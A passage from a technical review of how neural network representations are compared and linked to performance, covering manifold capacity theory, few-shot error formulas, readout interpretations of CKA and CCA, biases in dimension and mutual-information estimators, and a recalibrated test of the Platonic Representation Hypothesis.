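Under the other main theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, strong alignment spreads upstream layer by layer, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". The theorem requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means they have no redundant units, and it can fail for an exceptional set of weights. That set has probability zero if weights are spread evenly over all possible values, but training does not spread them evenly, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it moves networks towards the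 exceptions. They also speculate that the need to save energy makes brains roughly minimal, and argue that artificial networks use a good share of their units, since larger models continue to perform better. No direct measurement supports either claim yet.

The theorem's assumption that units align at the late layer seems to me the weakest part of the argument. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that good performance on a hard task eventually forces units to align, but the shuffled circle shows that almost identical output probabilities don't guarantee alignment at that layer. A version of the theorem allows approximate alignment, but it multiplies the squared error at the late layer by a constant for every layer the error passes through. If the error could double at each layer, ten layers would multiply its square by about a million. Nobody has calculated the constants for real architectures.

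Even where the theorems hold, some measures are still unreliable. Strong alignment ignores the scale of each unit, so the square and the rectangle are perfectly aligned in this sense, yet their CKA is 0.71. Yamins and Nayebi show that the similarity table used in RSA splits into a core that reflects the task and a remainder from sources such as duplicated units, and that the remainder can dominate. They propose removing the remainder before comparing networks. Their result is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the search for the right measure of similarity is largely moot. In transformers, the matching applies to units inside the attention and feedforward blocks but not to the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Researchers often record language model activity from the residual stream.

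The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, the fit of a linear regression from one network to another should track behaviour better than uncorrected RSA or CKA does. An existing comparison found the reverse, but it included many poorly performing networks with random filters, which the prediction does not cover.

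## Theorems that derive performance from geometry

The link between geometry and performance is strongest when it is proved, rather than inferred from a correlation with a measure such as dimension. To prove it, a theorist starts with a task and a rule for reading the activity, calculates how well the rule performs, and sees which properties of the activity appear in the answer. Those properties necessarily affect performance, at least for that task and rule. Most of this work comes from theoretical neuroscience, and nearly all of it assumes a linear readout.

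### How many objects a layer can separate

Suppose a layer of $N$ neurons responds to $P$ objects, such as dogs, cups and chairs. Each object appears in many positions and sizes, so it evokes a cloud of response patterns, called its *object manifold*. Suppose also that each object has a random label, plus or minus. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) shows that, for large $N$, the *load* $P/N$ determines whether one weighted sum of the neurons' responses can be positive for every pattern of every plus object and negative for every pattern of every minus object. Below a critical load, called the *manifold capacity*, such a sum almost always exists, and above it such a sum almost never exists.

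For single points the capacity is 2, which follows from a counting argument that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If the points have no special alignments, a plane through the origin can produce

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

of the $2^P$ possible labellings. Dividing by $2^P$ gives the probability of fewer than $N$ heads in $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 100 neurons and 200 points, that means fewer than 100 heads in 199 tosses, which has a probability of exactly one half. With 150 points, all but about 2 labellings in 100,000 work. With 250 points, fewer than 1 in 1,000 do.

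Real objects take up more room than points. Imagine that each manifold extends without limit in $D$ directions. A readout that gives the whole manifold one label must ignore all $D$ of them, so $P$ manifolds use up $PD$ of the layer's $N$ dimensions, and the readout has to separate the centres in what is left. Setting $P = 2(N-PD)$ gives

$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{1}{D+\tfrac12}.$$

A single point therefore uses half a dimension, and each direction in which an object can vary without limit uses one more. With $D=10$ such directions, the capacity is just under 0.1 objects per neuron, so 100 neurons can separate about 10 objects, compared with 200 single points.

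Actual manifolds have a limited size, so their capacity lies between these two extremes. Chung and colleagues found that it is close to the capacity of balls with a suitable radius $R_M$ and dimension $D_M$, which they compute from *anchor points*. Near capacity, the weights of the separating plane are a combination of at most one anchor point from each manifold (or from its convex hull). A manifold's anchor point depends on the labels and on the positions of the other manifolds, so varying these produces a distribution of anchor points. The radius measures how widely the anchor points spread relative to the distances between manifolds, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread in. The dimension counts only variation that gets in the way of a separating plane, so it differs from both the participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension. For small manifolds, it is often much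 lower than an estimate from the covariance matrix.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give a simple approximation:

$$\text{capacity} \approx \frac{1 + R_M^{-2}}{D_M}.$$

In this approximation, a radius of 1 and a dimension of 20 give a capacity of 0.1, and so do a radius of 0.5 and a dimension of 50. (The approximation fails for tiny manifolds, where it grows without limit although the true capacity cannot exceed 2.) When the radius is small, only the product $R_M\sqrt{D_M}$ matters, a trade-off that *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) also describes. Layers with quite different geometry can therefore have the same capacity. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) gives this as a reason to report geometry as well as task performance. Dimension alone does not determine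 capacity, even in the theory that links the two.

Capacity also falls when the centres of different manifolds are correlated. If dogs and wolves lie close together, a labelling that puts them on opposite sides is hard to satisfy. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) points out that such clusters may still help with a particular task, such as telling animals from tools. Capacity averages over all labellings, including many with no practical use.

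### Testing capacity in image networks and brains

Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on AlexNet and VGG-16, two early deep image classifiers. They used sets of 50 object classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and treated each class's highest-scoring images as a manifold. Across the layers of AlexNet, the mean dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the mean radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity was no better than for randomly grouped images at the input, but about ten times better by the last layers. The same architecture with random weights showed very little of this improvement.

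The theory assumes very large numbers of neurons and objects, so Cohen and colleagues also measured capacity directly, by searching for separating planes. The measured capacity agreed well with the theoretical value. The researchers also confirmed that the number of separable objects grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

Enlarging each recorded manifold around its centre lowered capacity, and randomising the centres raised it, especially in the early layers. Replacing the manifolds with balls of the same radius and dimension reproduced the measured capacity well. Balls with a layer's measured dimension but the input's radius reached 90 per cent of the full capacity in early layers, falling to 55 per cent in the last ones. Balls with the measured radius but the input's dimension improved capacity only slightly, so the fall in dimension accounted for most of the gain.

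These edits show what determines capacity, but not how the network's classifications would change, because the network never ran on the edited activity. There is less evidence linking capacity to accuracy. VGG-16 classifies better than AlexNet and had a higher capacity in its last layers, and residual networks, a later design, continued the trend.

The original theory treats the positions and orientations of different manifolds as unrelated, which real data violate. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, introduced a framework called GLUE, which includes these relations. Its formula for capacity is

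$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity}} = \frac{1}{P}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\,\big\lVert \text{projection of } t \text{ onto the cone}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $t$ is a vector of random Gaussian numbers, one per neuron. The cone contains every positive combination of one point from each manifold, with the signs of some points flipped by randomly chosen labels. The maximum is over the choice of points. The squared length of $t$ averages one per dimension, so the squared length of its projection measures how many dimensions the manifolds use up. For single points in unrelated directions, each point contributes only when $t$ has a positive component along it, so its contribution averages one half, as in Cover's result.

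The maximising points are the anchor points. GLUE uses them to compute a radius, a dimension and three alignments: between the centres of different manifolds, between their directions of variation, and between the centre of one manifold and the directions of variation of another. An analyst can then trace a change in capacity to changes in these quantities.

Chou and colleagues applied GLUE to more than seven neuroscience datasets covering several species, tasks and recording methods. They report that task-relevant manifolds became easier to separate along the cortical hierarchy, during learning, and as activity unfolded over time. This consistency is encouraging. But the experimenter chooses what counts as a manifold, and a rise in capacity means only that a linear readout could separate the conditions with fewer neurons. Testing whether the animal benefits requires comparing the geometry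 with its choices, as some later studies of learning do.

### Telling kinds of learning apart

A network can learn a task while its hidden layers barely change, which researchers call *lazy* learning. In *rich* learning, the hidden layers come to represent features useful for the task. Both can raise test accuracy, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them well.

Chou, Le and colleagues trained two-layer networks on synthetic clouds of points, and two deeper classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They used a scale factor to control how rich the learning was. Capacity rose more during training when learning was richer. In the synthetic tests, capacity distinguished the settings better than accuracy, the size of the weight changes or the CKA between the representation and the labels. When they instead varied the quality of the features before training, CKA ranked the networks in the wrong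 order.

They also prove a theorem about a two-layer network with a fixed random readout after one training step. Capacity increases with the learning rate, which represents richness in this model, and accuracy increases with capacity. The second result is weaker than it sounds because accuracy and capacity both rise with the learning rate, so one automatically increases with the other. Accuracy would also increase with any other measure that rose with the learning rate.

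Some networks performed similarly but differed in geometry. As training of the two-layer networks moved from lazy to rich, both radius and dimension shrank. With still richer training, the radius grew again while the dimension shrank further. Recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks reached about the same final capacity whether their initial weight matrices had low or high rank, but the low-rank networks ended up with a larger radius and a smaller dimension. Weight changes alone had suggested that the low-rank networks learned more, but capacity showed that they had started from worse features and caught up.

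In one of their experiments, they took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to classify pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Probe accuracy improved with moderately rich training and dropped sharply when training was very rich, although accuracy on the original classes kept improving. The capacity of the new classes correlated strongly with probe accuracy, so it reflected a failure that test accuracy on the original classes did not show. This correlation is partly expected, since capacity describes how well a linear readout can separate the classes and a probe is a linear readout. The geometric cause of the drop differed between architectures. In VGG-11 the radius grew and centres became more aligned with other classes' directions of variation, while in ResNet-18 the dimension rose.

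### Learning from a few examples

Capacity assumes a readout that can take every pattern of every object into account. A child who has seen one giraffe has much less to go on. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky addressed this problem in 2022 with a signal-to-noise formula for few-shot learning. A natural readout for it averages the $m$ examples seen from each of two categories and assigns a new input to the category with the nearer average. For categories with equal spread, a simplified calculation gives

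$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{\delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD} + \delta^2 v\left(1+\dfrac1m\right)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the two centres divided by the radius of a category, $D$ is the participation ratio of the variation within a category, and $v$ is the share of that variation along the line between the centres. The error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR.

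The numerator is the signal, which grows as the centres move apart. The first noise term arises because the new input and the stored examples deviate from their category's centre, and these deviations can overlap by chance. Random deviations in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap shrinks as $D$ rises. Averaging more examples also reduces the overlap. The second noise term comes from variation that points towards the other category, which makes some inputs look like members of it.

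With $\delta^2 = 0.5$, one example per category and no variation along the line between centres, a dimension of 16 gives an SNR of 1 and an error rate of 16 per cent. A dimension of 64 gives an SNR of 2 and an error rate of 2.3 per cent. But if 5 per cent of the variation lies along that line, the error at dimension 64 rises back to 16 per cent, and more examples cannot bring it below about 6 per cent.

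Higher dimension reduces few-shot error, even though it lowers manifold capacity. These results are compatible because capacity requires the readout to classify every pattern of every object correctly, while few-shot error concerns a typical new input. Each extra direction adds patterns that could be misclassified, but it also makes a misleading overlap less likely for a typical input. Whether low dimension goes with good performance therefore depends on the task and the readout.

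### One formula for many related tasks

*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) considers many tasks that depend on the same latent variables $z$. For an image of an object, these might be the object's position, size and angle. Each task divides the space of latent variables with a flat boundary, such as left versus right or large versus small. The readout learns from $p$ labelled examples by a Hebbian rule, which sets each neuron's weight to the average, over the examples, of its activity times the label ($+1$ or $-1$). When both labels are equally common, the weights are proportional to the difference between the average activity patterns of the two classes.

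Averaged over random tasks, the error on new inputs is

$$E = \frac1\pi\tan^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p\,c^2\,\mathrm{PR}} + \frac1f + \frac1s - 1}.$$

The participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}$ is the familiar one. Let $\Psi$ be the covariance matrix of the neurons, $\Omega$ that of the latent variables, $\Phi$ the covariance between neurons and latent variables, and $\Sigma = \Psi - \Phi\Omega^{-1}\Phi^\top$ the variation that the latent variables don't explain. Then the other three terms, which Wakhloo and colleagues had already defined in a 2024 preprint, are

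$$c = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Phi\Phi^\top)}{\operatorname{tr}\Psi\,\operatorname{tr}\Omega},\quad f = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Phi\Phi^\top)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Omega\,\operatorname{tr}(\Phi^\top\Phi\,\Omega^{-1}\Phi^\top\Phi)},\quad s = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Phi\Phi^\top)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Omega\,\operatorname{tr}(\Phi^\top\Sigma\,\Phi)}.$$

The *neural-latent correlation* $c$ measures how strongly the neurons follow the latent variables overall. The *signal-signal factorization* $f$ is high when different latent variables drive the activity in perpendicular directions and with equal strength. The *signal-noise factorization* $s$ is high when unrelated variation lies outside those directions. Error falls as $c$, $f$, $s$ or the participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}$ rises. More examples reduce the contribution of $c$ and $\mathrm{PR}$ to the error towards zero, but they don't remove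 the error caused by poor factorization.

A continuous version of the earlier square makes this concrete. Two independent Gaussian variables each drive one neuron, with equal strength and no noise. Then $c = 0.5$, $\mathrm{PR} = 2$ and $f = 1$, and with 100 examples the formula gives an error of 5.6 per cent, which falls towards zero as examples accumulate. (The formula holds for large populations, so two neurons serve only as an illustration.)

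Adding the random third neuron from the first section raises the participation ratio to 3, but it also lowers $c$ to one third and raises the error to 6.8 per cent. The error would be just as high if the third neuron signalled whether the two variables have the same sign. No flat boundary between the variables depends on that information, so the formula counts it as noise. A rise in dimension therefore lowers the error only if the other terms stay the same.

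Wakhloo and colleagues also derived the representation that minimises the error. It keeps independent variables in perpendicular directions, and its dimension depends on the amount of data. With few examples, it gives little variance to the variables that matter less for the tasks, while with many it spreads variance more evenly, so its dimension rises and its correlation with the latent variables falls. The preprint also discusses the earlier few-shot result that higher-dimensional object classes are easier to recognise from few examples. The participation ratio enters the error in a similar way in both theories, but in Wakhloo and colleagues' theory a representation can't raise its dimension without affecting the other terms, and the best compromise with few examples is a lower dimension.

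The proof assumes Gaussian variables and large populations, so only tests can show how well it applies to real data. Its predictions closely matched the measured errors in small trained and untrained networks. In the trained networks, dimension rose sharply at each nonlinear step and correlation fell, but the error barely changed, so dimension alone was a poor predictor of readout error.

A harder test used a network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in natural images. The 24 coordinates are far from Gaussian. The formula's predictions were slightly biased but explained 98.8 per cent of the variance in the readout's error across measurements. When its assumptions fail, the formula is better at ranking representations than at giving exact error rates.

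Wakhloo and colleagues tested the formula on existing macaque recordings from two visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, made while two monkeys viewed 64 objects in varying positions, sizes and angles. One of the readout's tasks was to distinguish chairs on the left of the screen from chairs on the right. The formula predicted the readout's error accurately in both areas. Error was lower in inferior temporal cortex than in V4. The clearest geometric difference was that unrelated variation overlapped much less with the useful directions in inferior temporal cortex.

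*Error equation predicts brain's ability to generalize*, a news article about the work in The Transmitter, reports that the four terms "accurately predicted future behavior". The macaque result doesn't support that wording, because the monkeys only looked at the pictures and the errors came from a readout that the researchers computed.

The rat data, recorded from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus as rats learned a spatial navigation task, are more closely tied to behaviour. According to The Transmitter, dimension started low and increased as performance improved. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, also reports that the recordings followed the trends predicted for an optimal code. This supports the theory, because the prediction was calculated without any rat data. But many things change while a rat learns, and a trend in the predicted direction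 is much weaker evidence than a match between predicted and observed errors. Valeria Fascianelli, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that dimension might shrink over time in tasks that involve finding hidden rules.

### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Similarity measures have a link to readouts too. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that CKA, CCA and several related scores all measure how well the outputs of linear readouts from two networks agree, averaged over many tasks. Let a task be a list $z$ of target values, one for each of $M$ inputs. For a representation $R$ with mean zero, the readout weights $w$ maximise

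$$\frac1M z^\top R\,w - \frac12\,w^\top G\,w,$$

where $G$ sets the cost of using large weights. One finds the best weights for each network, takes the inner product of the two outputs, averages over random targets and normalises.

If the penalty is the same for every weight, so that $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the result equals linear CKA. Each neuron's best weight is then proportional to its covariance with the target, which is again the Hebbian rule. If the penalty is instead on the variance of the readout's output, so that $G$ is the neurons' covariance matrix, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation.

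This explains the scores of the square and the rectangle. The rectangle's first neuron has ten times the activity, so the Hebbian rule gives it ten times the weight, and it contributes a hundred times as much to the output. The rectangle's readouts therefore mostly follow the first neuron, while the square's follow both, and the average agreement is 0.71. Under the other penalty, the weights compensate for the stretching and the agreement is 1. So the old dispute over whether to prefer CKA or CCA is partly about how hard it is for a later stage to amplify a weak signal, which can in principle be tested in a given system.

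To obtain the standard scores from this average, however, Harvey and colleagues assume that the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated, so two nearly identical photographs of one dog get unrelated targets. Few useful tasks are like this. A high average can also hide disagreement on the task of interest, especially if that task depends on directions with little variance. Instead of relying on the average, researchers can use the same mathematics to compute the agreement for a chosen task or find the tasks with the best and worst agreement.

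Harvey and colleagues also connect the Procrustes distance to readouts. After suitable normalisation, with each representation's total variance set to 1, they show that

$$\frac{\mathcal P^4}{\mathcal R} \;\le\; \text{mean squared difference between readouts} \;\le\; \frac{4\mathcal P^2 - \mathcal P^4}{\mathcal R},$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the Procrustes distance and $\mathcal R$ is the participation ratio of the difference between the two networks' tables of inner products. If $\mathcal P$ is small, the readouts must agree closely. The converse can fail. With $\mathcal P = 1$, the mean squared difference lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when $\mathcal R$ is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 when $\mathcal R$ is 50. Two networks can therefore look far apart by Procrustes and still support nearly the same readouts on average.

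### The readout is an assumption

All these theorems describe what a particular readout would do with the activity, which may differ from what the system itself does with it. For example, the two networks from the previous section whose hidden layers form the square and the rectangle have identical outputs. But Wakhloo and colleagues' formula gives the continuous square an error of 5.6 per cent after 100 examples and the stretched version an error of 25 per cent, which more data would barely improve. The formula is correct for a Hebbian readout, but that is the wrong readout for the stretched network, whose outgoing weights compensate for the stretching.

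A linear readout can also underestimate what a system can use. In the early layers of deep image networks, manifold capacity stays near its lower bound, so it reveals little about what those layers accomplish. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (Mignacco, Chou and Chung, 2024) extends the theory to a readout that switches between sets of weights depending on which region of activity space the pattern falls in. For single points, two perpendicular switching planes create four regions and raise capacity from 2 to 8. With this readout, capacity increases even across the early layers. The activity is the same in both analyses, so whether those layers make progress depends on the readout the analyst chooses.

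The assumption of a linear readout is most reasonable at the last hidden layer of a classifier, because the network computes its class scores as weighted sums of that layer's activity. Even there, training produces one set of weights for one set of labels, whereas capacity concerns the best possible weights for random labels. For middle layers and brain areas, the later stages are nonlinear and usually unknown. Researchers can then use a theorem to decide which geometric properties to measure if the readout is roughly linear, but they have to use the system's own outputs or choices to check that it is.

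## Tests on data where the right answer is known

Quantities such as the participation ratio are given in theorems about readouts, but researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of inputs and, in a brain, from a small fraction of the neurons. They can check an estimator on synthetic data generated so that the true dimension, information content or similarity is known. Several popular estimators fail this check at ordinary sample sizes. Their errors often grow with the width of the network, and wider networks tend to perform better, so an uncorrected measure can correlate with performance only because both vary with width.

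### Dimension from too few samples

Chun and colleagues built a dataset with a known participation ratio. Each input is a list of 50 independent Gaussian numbers, and each neuron responds with its own random weighted sum of them, plus noise. With unlimited inputs and neurons, the noise-free participation ratio is 50. The usual practice is to apply the formula to whatever matrix one has recorded. For this recipe, with true dimension $d$, $P$ inputs, $Q$ neurons and no noise, a short calculation gives

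$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac1d + \frac1P + \frac1Q.$$

With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the estimate is 25, half the true value. Worse, the estimate is 45 both for a system with 500 dimensions recorded with 100 inputs and 100 neurons and for a system with 50 dimensions recorded with 1,000 of each.

The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of four activities. When the same input or neuron appears twice in a product, the product contains the square of a chance fluctuation, which does not average out. Chun and colleagues leave those products out of both averages. A ratio of two unbiased averages is still slightly biased, but their corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. If researchers show each input twice, they can also average out noise that differs between presentations by multiplying activity from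 one presentation by activity from the other.

Nobody knows the true dimension of real recordings, so Chun and colleagues checked whether the estimate from a small part of each dataset matched the estimate from the whole. They used recordings from mice, macaques and people viewing natural images. The corrected estimate changed least. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test, because an estimator can be stable and still be wrong.

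They also measured the last layer of a Llama 3 language model, which has 4,096 neurons, on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. A sample of 48 sentences cannot give a participation ratio above 47, and the uncorrected estimate was much too low. But it still showed roughly how dimension rises and falls from layer to layer. Comparisons between layers on the same inputs are therefore more reliable than the values themselves, and comparisons between studies with different numbers of inputs are the least reliable.

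### Noise and curvature

TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours, tends to give too high an estimate when data are noisy. Chun and colleagues tested it on neurons that respond with the sine of a random weighted sum of the inputs, which produces a curved surface of known dimension. With noise about a third as strong as the signal, TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension. Noise in hundreds of neurons pushes each point off the surface in hundreds of directions, so at distances smaller than the noise, the cloud of points has as many dimensions as there are neurons. This affects TwoNN because it uses only the closest points.

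According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), collecting more data may not help and can even hurt, because it brings neighbours closer together. Larger neighbourhoods can reduce the effect of noise, but most estimators assume the neighbourhood is flat, and a large piece of a curved surface isn't. In the survey's tests, curvature made no difference on noiseless data. When noise was added, both the bias and the variance of the estimates worsened faster on highly curved surfaces. Some researchers therefore estimate how many dimensions are enough to describe the data at a chosen scale, instead of the true dimension.

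As a partial remedy, Chun and colleagues compute the corrected participation ratio inside a small ball around each point and shrink the ball until it holds only four points. On the sine data, this method recovered the true dimension despite the noise. On recordings from macaque visual cortex, it gave a much lower value than TwoNN, which suggests that some published TwoNN values for brains mostly reflect noise.

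*Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (2025) reports that the dimension estimators it tested against had more bias and variance at small sample sizes, especially on curved and high-dimensional surfaces. Even a method designed to account for curvature substantially overestimated dimension when the surrounding space had many more axes than the surface. A sample that looks large can still be too small, because the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$. On a 12-dimensional surface, halving that distance takes 4,096 times as many points, so even ten thousand text sequences cover the surface thinly.

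The standard test surfaces described in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) have between 1 and 70 dimensions and sit in spaces with 3 to 96 axes. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) uses 24 surfaces, varies the sample from 625 to 5,000 points and adds four levels of noise. A language model layer has 768 axes or more, so an estimator can do well on the standard surfaces without having been tested on data with that many axes. Researchers also test estimators on real datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They believe its dimension is between 8 and 11, but the true value is unknown.

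### A ceiling on mutual information

If two variables always share the same value, drawn from $M$ equally likely labels, their mutual information is $\ln M$ nats. A researcher with $N$ samples can judge the size of $M$ only from repeated labels, which are rare until $N^2$ approaches $M$. A million samples without a repeat are about as likely when $M=10^{13}$ as when $M=10^{100}$, although the mutual information is 30 nats in the first case and 230 in the second. A lower bound computed from such a sample therefore cannot exceed about 30 nats if it must hold for every possible distribution.

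David McAllester and Karl Stratos turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020). They proved that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information, if it assumes nothing about the distribution, cannot exceed the order of $\ln N$. For a million samples, $\ln N$ is about 14 nats, or 20 bits. (The exact ceiling includes constants, and the argument from repeats gives about twice this value.)

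The theorem limits what one can guarantee, but an estimator may still return a larger number and be right if its assumptions about the distribution hold. The ceiling matters little for class labels, since a representation can carry at most 6.9 nats about 1,000 equally common classes. It does matter for the information that a layer carries about the input itself, which is central to the dispute over the information bottleneck theory of learning.

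Researchers can test mutual information estimators on distributions whose mutual information is known. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, it is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.83 nats when the correlation is 0.9. Cubing one variable leaves the mutual information unchanged, because cubing is invertible, but makes the data non-Gaussian. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż et al., 2023) used invertible transformations like this to build a benchmark of 40 distributions, and no estimator was best on all of them. Heavy tails, high mutual information, and dependence confined to a few of many dimensions all caused errors. A good score on Gaussian data is therefore poor evidence that an estimator will work on activations.

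Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, applied the same kind of check to trained networks. Their measure is an entropy: it captures how much one learns about the distance between two inputs in network B from knowing that they are nearest neighbours in network A. They trained pairs of two-layer linear networks on separate noisy samples of one linear task. For such a pair they could calculate the correlation between the two learned representations,

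$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1),$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data and $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The measure should then equal $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)-\tfrac12\rho^2$, and the estimates from trained networks agreed with this prediction.

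The formula also shows that a better-aligned pair can perform worse. With an SNR of 10, the correlation is 0.50 at $\alpha=1.1$ and 0.42 at $\alpha=0.5$. But by the standard formula for linear regression, the error on new inputs is about 1.0 times the signal variance at $\alpha=1.1$ and 0.6 times at $\alpha=0.5$. Umar and Laio found a similar mismatch between alignment and generalisation in nonlinear networks and on real classification tasks.

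### Similarity between unrelated networks

A similarity measure is easiest to test when the right score is 0. For example, two networks might each have $d$ neurons whose responses to $n$ inputs are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The networks have nothing in common, so their similarity score should be 0.

Linear CKA is far from 0 in this case. Off the diagonal of its tables of inner products, $S$ and $S'$, an entry compares two different inputs, so it averages zero and has variance $d$. On the diagonal, an entry compares an input with itself and is about $d$. In the numerator of CKA, $\operatorname{tr}(SS')$, one multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The off-diagonal products cancel, and the $n$ diagonal ones add up to $nd^2$. In the denominator, one multiplies each table by itself, nothing cancels, and the total is about $nd^2+n^2d$. Therefore

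$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two unrelated networks of width 4,096 score 0.8 on 1,024 inputs. With 100,000 inputs they score 0.04.

The calculation assumes isotropic features, whose variance is the same in every direction. If the variance differs between directions, the participation ratio replaces $d$. A layer of 4,096 neurons with a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of only about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, so width alone is a poor guide to how inflated a CKA value is.

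Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for unequal widths:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_1}{d_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{d_2}{d_2+n+1}}.$$

One test compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. The formula gives a score that rises from 0.07 with 10 neurons to 0.71 with 250,000, even though the matrices are unrelated.

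The problem is especially serious in neuroscience, where a scan yields many measurements but an experiment has time for few images. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Uncorrected CKA increased over the layers of both networks, even when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that deeper layers are more brain-like. The shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. For functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the unshuffled scores were slightly higher.

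The usual correction, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal entries, which cause the inflation. With it, Murphy and colleagues found scores of zero for random and shuffled data, a small positive score for fMRI and no alignment for MEG. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a paper on representations of text that language models generate, reports that adding random noise to a representation or shuffling its inputs raised uncorrected CKA but not debiased CKA.

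Debiased CKA can instead be too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the score can be arbitrarily low for two perfectly aligned populations, and that the error grows with their dimension. Suppose both populations encode the same $d$ independent variables through random weighted sums, and researchers record $Q$ neurons from each. The score is about $Q/(Q+d)$, so with 100 neurons and 300 variables it is 0.25 instead of 1. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for both the sampled inputs and the sampled neurons.

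Other measures have different chance levels. For unrelated data, RSA stays near zero, mean CCA peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs, and mutual $k$-nearest neighbours stays at $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These differences matter for a prominent claim about large models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. In their main test, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how often the ten nearest neighbours of a picture matched those of its caption. Better language models matched vision models more closely.

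Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They identified two ways in which size alone can raise a score. Wider models score higher by chance on measures such as CKA, and the widths in this test ranged from a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which rises with the number of comparisons. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

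Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, so that captions no longer match pictures.
3. Recompute every score and again keep the maximum. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Pool the real maximum with the shuffled ones and take the value at the 95th percentile, $\tau$, as the threshold.
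5. Report the calibrated score, $(\text{observed}-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if that is negative.

After correction, a CKA of 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. The maximum for the shuffled data has to come from the same search over layers as the maximum for the real data. In tests, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still left scores somewhat inflated.

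On synthetic data with no relationship, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width, depth and type of noise tested, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5 per cent. On synthetic data with a shared signal, the method detected the signal readily as it grew stronger. These checks establish that the procedure identifies similarity above chance. They provide less evidence about whether differences between calibrated scores are meaningful, which a claim about convergence requires.

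All 204 pairs of vision and language models were more similar than expected by chance, by both CKA and nearest neighbours. The disagreement is over the trend, which Gröger and colleagues measured as the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
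| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
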